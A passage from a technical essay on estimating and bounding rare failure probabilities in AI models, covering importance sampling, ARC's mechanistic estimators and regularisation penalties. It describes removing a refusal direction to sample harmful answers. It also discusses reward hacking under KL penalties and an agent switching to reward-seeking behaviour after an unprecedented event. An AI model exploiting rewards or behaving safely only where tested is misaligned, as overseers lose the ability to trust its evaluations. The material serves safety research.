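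Suppose the chatbot also fails on 90 of the other prompts, perhaps because they are in a language the tester didn't consider. The true p is then 10^-4. Each of these 90 prompts has a weight of about 2, and 10,000 draws include only 0.45 of them on average.

| Draws that hit one of the 90 prompts | Chance | Typical estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.8% | 10^-5 |
| 1 | 28.7% | 2.1 × 10^-4 |
| 2 or more | 7.5% | 4.1 × 10^-4 or higher |

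The average over these outcomes is still 10^-4, so the estimate is unbiased. But almost two-thirds of the time, it is about ten times too low. The tester cannot detect this from the results, because they see about 50 failures on dose prompts and calculate an error of only 14%. If the tester had drawn only dose prompts, the estimate would be ten times too low however many they drew.

The ideal Q would produce only failing inputs, in proportion to their probability under D. Every draw would then have a weight of p, so a single draw would be enough to find p. But constructing this Q requires knowing all the failing inputs, so testers can only approximate it.

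### Reaching a failure in stages

Another approach is multilevel splitting, which Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described in 1951 in work on particle transmission. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks. The method needs a risk score that rises as the system gets closer to failing and reaches 0 when it fails. For an image classifier, this can be the highest score the classifier gives any wrong label minus the score it gives the right one.

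1. Draw 10,000 inputs from D and calculate their risk scores.
2. Set a level at the score that the top tenth of the inputs reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the remaining inputs until there are 10,000 again, and change each copy in 1,000 small random steps. A rule for accepting or refusing steps keeps the copies above the level and spreads them out as D would.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches 0, then multiply together the fractions that survived each level.

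If p is 3 × 10^-8, about a tenth of the inputs survive each of the first seven levels and about 30% survive the last. This takes roughly 70 million runs of the network. Random testing would find about two failures in the same number of runs. The tester can multiply the fractions without assuming independence, because each fraction is measured only among inputs that have already reached the previous level.

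Webb and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 safety properties. Multilevel splitting found violations of all 172, while ten billion random samples missed eight. A typical run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for random sampling. Its estimates also agreed with those from random sampling on an image classifier with about two million parameters.

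If p is 0, the level never reaches 0 and the method would run forever, so Webb and colleagues stop it when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and return 0. A result of 0 does not prove that p is below the minimum, because the random steps may have missed a separate region of failures. The method also needs the risk score to rise as inputs approach a failure. If a network misbehaves only when its input contains an exact password, and an input with nine of the ten characters right scores no higher than any other, the levels do not guide the samples towards the failure.

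### Sampling harmful answers from an unsafe model

A language model's answers are partly random, so a tester can apply importance sampling to the answers as well as the inputs. Angell and colleagues fix a prompt and estimate its elicitation probability, here the chance that the model gives a harmful answer. They draw answers from an unsafe version of the model and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. They can calculate both probabilities exactly by multiplying the probabilities that each model assigns to the answer's tokens.

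To make the unsafe version, the researchers run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and average its activations, the values inside the network, over each set. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with refusing. They partly remove this direction from the activations while the model generates text, so it refuses less often without additional training.

Removing more of the direction produces more harmful answers, but the original model might almost never give those answers, in which case their weights are close to zero and they add little to the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the unsafe version close to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities at each token and letting the original model finish the answer after a certain number of tokens. They choose the steering strength, the mixing proportion and the switching point using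 trial samples on a tenth of the prompts. The best settings give the most probability to the harmful answers that the original model is most likely to write.

The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about 10^-4. At that probability, ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 500 attempts. Overall, the paper's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

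The evidence at 10^-4 is weaker than this suggests, because the researchers checked their estimates against only 10,000 ordinary answers per prompt. At that probability, one of the 10,000 answers would be harmful on average, and seeing exactly one gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4. The comparison also left out prompts with no harmful answers among the 10,000. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the reference values are less reliable at very low probabilities.

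A sample of 10,000 answers is too small to check estimates of much smaller probabilities. The model Phi-4 was estimated to have a 5 × 10^-12 probability of giving a harmful answer when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Rewording the question without changing its meaning raised the estimate by a factor of 300 million, to 1.5 × 10^-3. The model may be that sensitive to wording, or the lower estimate may have missed some of the ways the model could comply.

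Mixing in the original model ensures that the unsafe version can produce every answer that the original can, which keeps the estimate unbiased. But if the original model makes up a tenth of the mixture for the first 20 tokens, the unsafe version may still be 10^20 times less likely than the original to produce a particular answer. A type of harm that steering makes less common might therefore never appear in the sample, like the 90 prompts in the chatbot example.

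The method requires access to the model's parameters and uses another language model to recognise harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tested it on single questions and on models that do not write out their reasoning first. Each estimate covers one prompt, so predicting failures in deployment also requires a way to account for unseen prompts, such as an extreme-value forecast.

### Four methods on small transformers

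Wu and Hilton studied three transformers, with 1, 2 and 4 layers, that always output the most likely next token. They estimated the probability of a "failure" over random inputs, where a failure meant outputting one particular target token.

They used eight input distributions:

- hexadecimal characters
- capitalised words from Python code
- Python code ending in a colon
- Python code starting with "if"
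- capital letters and punctuation after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:"
- English words
- Spanish words
- lists that match letters to words, such as "A for American R for Return".

Each input had between 21 and 34 tokens, and every token was drawn independently of the others.

The researchers estimated the true probabilities by running each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. The values are only approximate at the lower end, since a probability of 10^-9 corresponds to about four occurrences. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 2^16 (65,536) model runs, in which even a token with probability 10^-5 would appear less than once on average.

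A language model gives every token a score, called a logit, and these models output the token with the highest logit. All four methods use the logits or the activations that produce them. Two are forms of importance sampling. The simpler one, independent token gradient importance sampling, changes how often each token appears at each position.

1. Draw 256 inputs, starting with the original distribution.
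2. Use the gradient, which measures how the target's logit responds to small changes in the input, to score how much each possible token at each position would raise that logit on average.
3. Multiply each token's original probability by exp(score/T), where T is an adjustable constant, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Draw the next 256 inputs from the new distribution, and repeat for 256 batches. The estimate is the average over all batches, with the usual weights.

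This method treats each position separately, so it can miss a target that appears only when, say, the last two tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling instead scores whole inputs, with

Q(x) proportional to D(x) × exp(target's logit on x / T).

Sampling from this distribution directly is impractical, so the method takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule ensures that the walk visits each input x with probability Q(x) in the long run. The method discards the first third of the walk, which still depends on the starting point, and reweights the rest.

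The other two methods are forms of activation extrapolation, which doesn't require any input that produces the target. Quadratic logit decomposition uses the last activations before the logits, a list of 512 numbers for each input.

1. Record these activations on 65,536 random inputs, and rescale them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal spread.
2. Find the smallest change from the average activations that would make the model output the target, and note its direction.
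3. Split each recorded list into a part along that direction, a, and the remainder, b.
4. Combine every a with every b, and calculate what fraction of the combinations would produce the target.

This gives 2^32 artificial samples from 2^16 real ones, and sorting the values of a avoids having to check every pair. The method relies on a and b being independent, but step 1 ensures only that they are uncorrelated.

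The benefit depends on how much each part contributes to the output. Suppose a and b are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, and p is 10^-9. If the target appears when a + b is large enough, the method needs about 32,000 samples to give a positive estimate reliably. It needs about 100,000 if the target appears when a + 2b is large enough, and about a billion, the same as random testing, if the target depends on a alone.

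The fourth method, Gaussian logit difference, records how far the target's logit is below the highest logit on each input, fits a normal distribution to this gap, and estimates the probability that the gap closes. The estimate is very sensitive to the fit. With an average gap of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, it is about 3 × 10^-7, but raising the standard deviation to 2.2 makes it almost ten times higher. Wu and Hilton used a slightly modified formula and intended the method only as a simple baseline.

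They scored the methods with the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate. An estimate of 0 would have an infinite loss, so they first replaced each estimate q with aq^c + b. For each target token, they chose a, b and c to minimise the loss on the other targets, using those targets' true probabilities. A developer estimating an unknown p would not have true values to fit, so this test is easier than a real application.

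The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. The "best constant" gives the same estimate for every target and stands in for random sampling, which would almost always return 0.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
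| Independent token gradient importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition on average at every model size, and the Gaussian fit was barely better than a constant. Quadratic logit decomposition had the lowest loss in only one of 24 cases, Spanish words in the one-layer model.

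Even the best method was not very accurate. Its loss of 1.48 is equivalent to that of an estimate 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. The constant's loss of 2.62 is equivalent to that of an estimate 5.3 times too low or 36 times too high.

The token-by-token method got worse as models grew, while the random walk did best on the largest model. Wu and Hilton think this is because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. Quadratic logit decomposition also got worse with model size. Many more samples helped it only up to a point, and it remained less accurate than importance sampling, which suggests that the presumption of independence caused much of the error.

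In the comparison, importance sampling had the advantage of about 256 times as many model runs in total for each distribution. It needs new samples for each target, whereas quadratic logit decomposition can use the same 65,536 samples for all 256 targets.

Wu and Hilton note that a simple filter could block a single unwanted token, so the failures that matter in practice are longer outputs or sequences of actions. Real prompts also don't consist of independent tokens. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well any of the four methods would work on a deployed model.

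### Modelling activations layer by layer

Importance sampling is useless if nobody can find a failing input, as in the hash function example. For such cases, the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests extending activation extrapolation to every layer. The method starts with a description of the input distribution and approximates the distribution of the first layer's activations. It then replaces the result with the closest distribution from a simple family, such as the normal distributions, and repeats both steps for each later layer. The final distribution gives an estimate of the failure probability.

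Each simplification can discard information that a later layer uses. Suppose a and b are independent random bits, and an early layer calculates c, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A later layer checks whether a + b + c is even. It always is, because the sum can only be 0 or 2. But any two of the three bits are independent, so a method that tracks only single bits and pairs will treat a, b and c as three independent coin tosses and estimate the probability of an even sum as 0.5 instead of 1.

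This error can grow quickly. If a failure requires 30 such checks on separate sets of bits to come out even, the method estimates its probability as 2^-30, or about 10^-9, even though the failure happens every time. Tracking dependence among three bits at a time would solve this example, but the method would still fail on similar examples with more bits.

### From random networks to trained ones

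Matolcsi reads Wu and Hilton's paper as a negative result. This seems fair for the experiment itself, because the Alignment Research Center hoped to find an alternative to searching for failures, and the methods that searched for failures did better. A researcher at the Center replied in 2026 to Matolcsi's wider criticism of its work, though not to this point. He writes that the criticism came out before much of what the Center now considers central to its research.

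The main change came in 2025, when the Alignment Research Center adopted the goal of competing with random sampling using mechanistic estimators. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that such estimators always exist, given the right information about a trained network's structure. The version for random networks requires estimators to match sampling only on average over networks with random parameters, so an estimator may do badly on some networks.

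The Center's method that outperformed sampling on wide random networks estimates a network's average output when its inputs are normally distributed. It tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones describe spread and correlation, and third-order ones can be used to detect dependence among three values, as in the example with three bits. The method calculates the cumulants of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. Including more cumulants takes longer but usually makes the estimate more accurate. But the Center measures accuracy by additive error, so a good estimate of the average may provide no information about rare outputs.

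The Alignment Research Center has also developed fairly general methods that compete with sampling on problems involving the average of a random product. The fraction of assignments that satisfy a 3-SAT formula is one such average. If each clause is 1 when true and 0 when false, the product of the clauses is 1 exactly when the formula is true. Like the result on wide networks, this work concerns random problems, so it does not show that the methods can handle the structure of a trained model.

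The Alignment Research Center's current methods for wide networks stop working well as the number of layers grows. The Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest in which entrants receive the parameters of random networks and must estimate their average outputs with limited computation. The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The networks now have 32 layers, according to jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, but the Center expects the best methods to avoid sampling completely.

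Nobody can work out from a model's parameters what its users will ask, so the Alignment Research Center accepts sampling as a way to learn about real prompts, but not about the model. It argues that the world has not been optimised to deceive anyone, but training may have shaped a model to look safe on the inputs that developers try.

For rare failures, this approach depends heavily on what the developer assumes about the inputs. Suppose a model fails when a single number x exceeds 5, and the developer assumes that x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If this is right and the true average is 0, p is about 3 × 10^-7. A hundred samples would typically estimate the average to within 0.1, and an error of that size changes the estimate of p by a factor of about 1.7. But if x has a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, with the same average and standard deviation,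 the true p is about 1,500 times higher.

The Alignment Research Center also studies extremely small trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. One model with 10 parameters receives only two numbers, so it just has to pick the smaller. It makes a mistake on about one input in 13,000, and the researchers calculated this rate from its parameters.

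The model's choice depends on the sign of a0x0 - a1x1. The values a0 and a1 are always positive, but they vary across six regions of the plane. In four of these regions, the model is always right. In the other two, it would always be right only if a0 and a1 were equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. The model therefore switches answers along a line tilted slightly from x0 = x1, and it is wrong for inputs between the two lines. These inputs make up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all directions in the plane. Inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is the same fraction, about one in 13,000.

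This is a real example of estimating the probability of a fairly rare failure in a trained network without searching for an instance of it. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of samples to match the estimate. But the researchers had to examine every region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a model with 32 parameters and 98.5% accuracy, they used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

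The Center has not yet matched sampling by analysing the parameters of a 432-parameter model that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Its researchers worked out approximately what five of the model's 16 hidden neurons do. One neuron, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. But they could not use this to estimate the model's accuracy well. The model's error rate of 4.7% is not rare, and a thousand random inputs would measure it to within about 0.7 percentage points. The Center would still consider matching sampling on this model a major breakthrough.

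## Regularisation terms that do not measure failure

The Alignment Research Center needed a lot of effort to work out the error rate of a network with only 32 parameters. Many regularisation terms are much easier to compute because they don't measure failures. Common ones penalise large parameters, outputs that change sharply when the input changes slightly, or outputs that differ from those of a trusted model. Any of these may make failures rarer in practice, but they differ in what they guarantee about the failure probability p.

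### Penalties on large parameters

A small sum of squared parameters does not guarantee a small p. An image classifier gives every label a score and picks the label with the highest one. If a developer halves every parameter in the last layer, this sum falls and all the scores halve. The classifier still picks the same labels, so it fails on the same images and p does not change.

A strong penalty can even make uncommon failures more frequent. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training photographs appeared in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 photographs showed a waterbird on land. The researchers divided the photographs into four groups by bird and background, and measured accuracy in the group where the network did worst. This accuracy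 was 60.0% with the usual penalty and 21.3% with a penalty 10,000 times stronger, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%. The strong penalty prevents the network from fitting every training example, and getting the smallest groups wrong raises the average training loss least.

### Weighting the worst cases

Another option is to replace the average loss with conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. With 1,000 examples and α = 1%, CVaR is the average loss on the ten examples with the highest loss. If no input is more than K times as likely in deployment as in testing, the highest possible average loss in deployment is the CVaR at α = 1/K.

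CVaR adds nothing if the loss is simply 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show that for a model that always gives the same output for the same input, it is then

CVaR = min(1, p/α).

For p = 10^-8 and α = 10^-6, the CVaR is 0.01. A model with a lower p never has a higher CVaR, so minimising p also minimises CVaR.

Models that choose their outputs partly at random can achieve a lower CVaR. Suppose five classifiers are each right on 90% of examples, and no two of them are wrong on the same example. Picking one at random for each input keeps the average accuracy at 90% but lowers the CVaR at α = 10% from 1, the value for any single classifier, to 0.2. This could matter a great deal for fairness, because no group of people gets a wrong answer every time. But random selection doesn't reduce p, so the expected number of failures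 in deployment stays the same.

CVaR is more useful with a loss that can take many values. In the earlier example, with a loss of 1,000 on failing inputs and p = 10^-8, failures make up 1% of the worst millionth of inputs. They therefore add about 10 to the CVaR at α = 10^-6, but hardly affect the average loss. As before, this doesn't help if the training set contains no failures.

With language models, developers can generate new responses during training instead of relying on a fixed set. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, RA-RLHF, that uses CVaR to target rare, high-risk responses. The paper's own method trains one model for many levels of risk aversion, so that users can choose a level afterwards. Generating more responses reaches further into the tail, but a failure that appears in none of them still has no effect on training.

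### Worst-group training

Worst-group training divides the training examples into groups and minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on the bird photographs, on recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities (few of whom were blond men), and on deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The table shows worst-group test accuracy with ordinary training and then with worst-group training.

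| Regularisation | Birds | Celebrities | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0%, 76.9% | 41.1%, 41.1% | 65.7%, 66.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3%, 84.6% | 37.8%, 86.7% | no improvement |
| Stopping training early | 6.7%, 86.0% | 25.0%, 88.3% | 66.0%, 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, worst-group training made much difference only on the bird photographs. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training example, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and worst-group training had little to improve. A strong weight penalty or a short training run leaves some errors in the training set, and worst-group training then determines which groups they fall in. This improved results for the worst group, but average accuracy was about one to three percentage points lower than with ordinary training under early stopping.

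*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical explanation that covers any method of reweighting training examples, including CVaR and worst-group training. A linear model with three parameters, all starting at 0, illustrates the idea. The model multiplies each parameter by the matching number in the input and adds up the results. The two training examples are the input (1, 0, 0) with target 1 and the input (0, 1, 0) with target 2. The first example can change only the first parameter, and the second example only the second. Giving the first example a hundred times more weight makes the first parameter reach its target sooner, but the parameters still end up at 1, 2 and 0. The model therefore outputs 0 on the input (0, 0, 1), however the examples were weighted.

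Zhai and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in linear models with more parameters than examples and in very wide neural networks, if training continues until the model fits all the examples and no example's weight shrinks to zero. A penalty on the model's weights makes a difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. The accuracies in the table are consistent with this.

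These assumptions are restrictive, since practical networks are not infinitely wide and developers often stop training early. Zhai and colleagues point to a newer classification loss that falls more slowly as the model becomes more confident. With this loss, the weights do affect the final linear model. They also suggest collecting more data or starting from a better pretrained model, because the examples and the starting point determine the result even when the weights don't.

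Worst-group training showed moderate benefits in later tests. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), it improved average group accuracy on most datasets, but two newer methods generally improved it more. On one artificial dataset, where the original network got nearly all the minority examples wrong, worst-group training corrected about half of them but made the network less accurate on the majority. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists more basic problems with methods that rely on groups. It is often unclear how to obtain the group labels, small groups contain too few examples to represent their variety, and the groups become even smaller when a dataset has several misleading patterns.

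The groups in these experiments are also common compared with rare failures. Blond men make up about 0.9% of the celebrity photographs, or 1,387 examples. A group that occurs once in a hundred million inputs would probably have no examples in the training set, and a developer would have to know about it to define it. Reweighting only changes how much each training example counts, so it cannot give weight to a failure that has no examples in the training set.

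### Smoothness and Gaussian inputs

Limiting how fast a model's output can change does provide some information about inputs that nobody has tested. A risk score f has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input a distance of 1 never changes the score by more than L, wherever the move starts. Suppose that the numbers in the input are independent and normally distributed (Gaussian), each with standard deviation s. A theorem from the 1970s then gives

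Pr[f(x) exceeds its mean by t or more] ≤ exp(-t²/(2L²s²)).

Setting the right-hand side to 10^-9 and solving for t gives

t = Ls√(2 ln 10^9) ≈ 6.4Ls.

If every failure has a risk score of at least 0, and the mean score is at least 6.4Ls below 0, then p is at most 10^-9. The bound doesn't depend on how many numbers the input contains, and using it doesn't require finding a failure or running a billion tests. It is also fairly tight. For a score that is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs, the true probability at this distance is about 6 × 10^-11, 16 times lower than the bound.

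The developer needs four things for this to be a sound upper bound:

- proof that L is a valid limit for all inputs
- proof that every failure has a score of at least 0
- a reliable estimate of the mean score
- good reason to believe that the inputs are Gaussian with standard deviation s.

The mean is easy to estimate. By the same theorem, the average score on 10,000 random inputs is within 0.065Ls of the mean, except with probability about two in a billion.

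The limit L is much harder to establish, and the bound on p is very sensitive to it. If the mean score is -10 and s is 1, the bound is about 2 × 10^-22 for L = 1, 4 × 10^-6 for L = 2, and 0.61 for L = 10, which is too large to be useful. Smoothness penalties usually measure and reduce the model's sensitivity at the training inputs, so a model can have a low penalty even if its score rises steeply in a region without training inputs. L can therefore look small from the penalty when it is actually large.

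A developer can instead limit each layer's Lipschitz constant during training and multiply the limits to get a valid L for the whole network. This product can be far higher than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and divides the second by 10, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 10 and the product is 100. Ten such pairs give a product of 10^20.

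Newhouse, Hess and colleagues encountered this problem with language models in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). Standard attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so they had to redesign it. They then trained a transformer with 145 million parameters on internet text. With L limited to 10, it predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. To match the ordinary transformer, they had to let the limit rise to 10^264.

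The model was probably far smoother than this figure suggests. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, while the ordinary transformer's was 148,480. But observations on a batch don't prove a limit for all inputs, and computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is intractable in general.

Smoothness has clearer benefits against small changes to an input. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers that were both right about 45% of the time, one with a limit of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. When the researchers altered the images to cause mistakes, the smoother network's accuracy fell more slowly. Smoothness reduces failures close to inputs that the network handles correctly, but not necessarily failures elsewhere.

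### Why language does not fit the Gaussian bound

Even when L is exact, the bound applies only to Gaussian inputs. For inputs with heavier tails, such as the earlier Laplace example, the true probability can exceed the bound by a large factor.

Prompts are even less like Gaussian noise. They consist of separate tokens, and adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, but adding Gaussian noise to these numbers doesn't produce the prompts that people write. Real prompts also form clusters. If one prompt in a million comes from someone trying to break the model, those prompts may be far from all the others, and even a very smooth score can be much higher for them.

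A related bound, which Colin McDiarmid published in 1989, works for separate tokens. If a prompt has n independently chosen tokens, and changing any one of them changes the score by at most c, then

Pr[the score exceeds its mean by t or more] ≤ exp(-2t²/(nc²)).

A bound of 10^-9 requires t to be about 18c for 30 tokens and 102c for 1,000 tokens. This bound would suit Wu and Hilton's artificial inputs, whose tokens are chosen independently, but not real prompts. Choosing tokens independently would almost never produce a particular 200-token jailbreak, but thousands of users can copy it from a website.

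### How much a KL limit allows

Penalties based on KL divergence don't require any assumption about the inputs. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To prevent the model from changing too much, they subtract a penalty and maximise

average reward - λ × KL divergence from a trusted model.

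Suppose that training ends with a KL divergence of d, and that the trusted model fails with probability p0. To find the highest possible failure probability p for the trained model, we can sort all outputs into failures and non-failures. Merging outputs in this way never increases the KL divergence, so the divergence between the two simplified distributions is at most d:

p ln(p/p0) + (1 - p) ln((1 - p)/(1 - p0)) ≤ d.

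For p0 = 10^-9 and d = 0.1 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), the largest p that satisfies this is about 0.0068. The first term is 0.0068 × ln(6.8 million) ≈ 0.107, and the second is about -0.007. The failure probability can therefore rise from one in a billion to about 0.7%, which raises the expected number of failures in ten billion uses from 10 to about 68 million. The bound cannot be improved, because it is reached exactly by a model that copies the trusted model but makes its failures 6.8 million times more common.

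| KL divergence (nats) | Highest p if p0 = 10^-9 | Highest p if p0 = 10^-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 6% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 52% | 23% |

Lowering the trusted model's failure probability, p0, by a factor of 100 billion lowers the worst-case failure probability by less than a factor of four, because p0 appears only inside a logarithm. Guaranteeing that a failure probability of 10^-9 at most doubles would require a KL divergence below about 4 × 10^-10, which is about as hard to confirm by sampling as the failure probability itself.

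The table covers the worst case, and training has no reason to make failures more common unless they earn a high reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the formula for the model that maximises the penalised reward exactly. It produces each output x with probability

(trusted model's probability of x) × exp(reward of x / λ) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the trusted model produces a certain output with probability 10^-9. If this output's reward is 2.1 higher than that of an ordinary answer, it gets multiplied by e^21, or about 1.3 billion, relative to the ordinary answer. It then becomes a common output.

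When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula also gives the much better guarantee that no output can become more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as it was. With λ = 1 this factor is 2.7, so a failure probability of 10^-9 stays below 3 × 10^-9. With λ = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000.

This holds only if training finds the exact maximum. If the penalised reward falls short of the maximum by δ, the trained model has a KL divergence of δ/λ from the ideal one. With λ = 1, a shortfall of 0.001, which is too small to notice in training, gives a divergence of 0.001 nats, which again allows a failure probability of about 0.01%.

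### Errors in the reward

Developers use KL penalties mainly because reward functions are imperfect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) modelled the reward as an answer's true value plus an error. They found that whether a KL penalty can keep the error under control depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose the trusted model's answers receive a reward above t with probability t^-3, which is heavy-tailed. Rewards above a million then occur with probability 10^-18. Now suppose training raises this probability to 10^-5. The average reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about

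10^-5 × ln(10^13) ≈ 0.0003.

If the enormous rewards are errors, the model is no more useful than before, and one answer in 100,000 exploits the reward function. With even larger rewards, the average reward can increase by as much as we like while the KL divergence is as small as we like. This model would look almost identical to the trusted model in ordinary testing.

If the probability of a reward above t is instead e^-t, the same change requires a large KL divergence. Raising the average reward by 10 in this way takes about 10 nats, however large the rare rewards are. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty keeps increasing the true value of the answers if true value has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it and not heavy-tailed.

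The heavy-tailed result shows that such models exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, networks that score answers. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with both, and 16,000 responses from a chat model with one. The chat responses' scores looked roughly normal. An automated search for high-scoring text also didn't find a way to raise the reward much with little KL divergence. Using the best text it found in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

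This is fairly good evidence about the middle of the distribution but weak evidence about the far tail, since 16,000 samples reveal little about events with probability 10^-9. The paper acknowledges that its search covered only a small part of the more than 10^2000 possible token sequences.

Errors that are not heavy-tailed can still cause trouble if they depend on an answer's true value. For example, if errors are large for mediocre answers and zero for very good and very bad ones, the answers with the highest rewards will mostly be mediocre ones with large errors. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found that too much training on a reward model makes answers worse.

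One remedy is to cap the reward, which rules out heavy tails but can introduce other errors. A trading system with capped rewards, for example, is penalised no more for a huge loss than for a large one.

Another remedy is to change the penalty. *Correlated Proxies* compared several in five environments and found that *Correlated Proxies* (2024)'s preferred measure, chi-squared divergence, often prevented exploitation of the reward better than KL divergence. This divergence averages the squared relative change in each output's probability, using the trusted model's probabilities as weights. The same sorting of outputs into failures and non-failures gives

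p ≤ p0 + √(D p0),

where D is the chi-squared divergence. For p0 = 10^-9 and D = 0.1, p is at most about 10^-5, compared with 0.7% for a KL divergence of 0.1. That is a large improvement, but it still allows failures to become 10,000 times more common.

### When the trusted model is an imitation

We have assumed so far that the trusted model is trustworthy. In practice, it is usually a language model trained to imitate text written by people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that keeping a model close to this imitator does not ensure that it stays close to the people being imitated.

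Their first argument uses an example in which people never take a certain action, but the imitation gives it a probability of 5%. Imitation training measures the KL divergence of the people from the imitation, which is only 0.05 nats. A trained model that also takes the action 5% of the time has zero KL divergence from the imitation. But its KL divergence from the people is infinite, because it does something they would never do.

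The main theorem is about an ideal imitator that predicts people's behaviour using Solomonoff's mixture of programs, which gives more weight to shorter programs. E is any event that has never happened before.

1. For each program in the mixture, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues the reward as effectively as possible.
2. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program starts with at least 2^-Δ times the weight of the original.
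3. Since E has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions, so no amount of data has changed the ratio of their weights.
4. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least 2^-Δ to switching to reward-seeking behaviour.

A trained agent can switch to that behaviour with certainty for a total penalty of at most Δ ln 2 nats. For Δ = 100, this is about 69 nats, however long the agent runs. Cohen and Hutter's disaster model keeps its relative weight for the same reason, which makes their agent cautious. Here, the retained weight is what limits the penalty for switching.

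More training data helps very little. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, so the shortest description of an event that hasn't happened yet gets longer. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The KL limit needed to prevent the switch can therefore rise only extremely slowly as the data grows.

They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral, in which an agent played a teacher talking to a student. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received the score as its reward. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few messages.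 After that, Mixtral had begun to predict silence, so staying silent added little. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent was silent less consistently. When another language model compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time.

The experiment illustrates how a total budget differs from a limit per token. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. By the earlier table, that is enough to make a one-in-a-billion event happen about half the time, so an agent could use a budget of this size to behave very differently. It is harder to test the claim that the policies with the highest reward are also simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't confirm this claim, and that today's imitators and training methods are too weak to validate the theorem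 directly.

### Imitators that abstain

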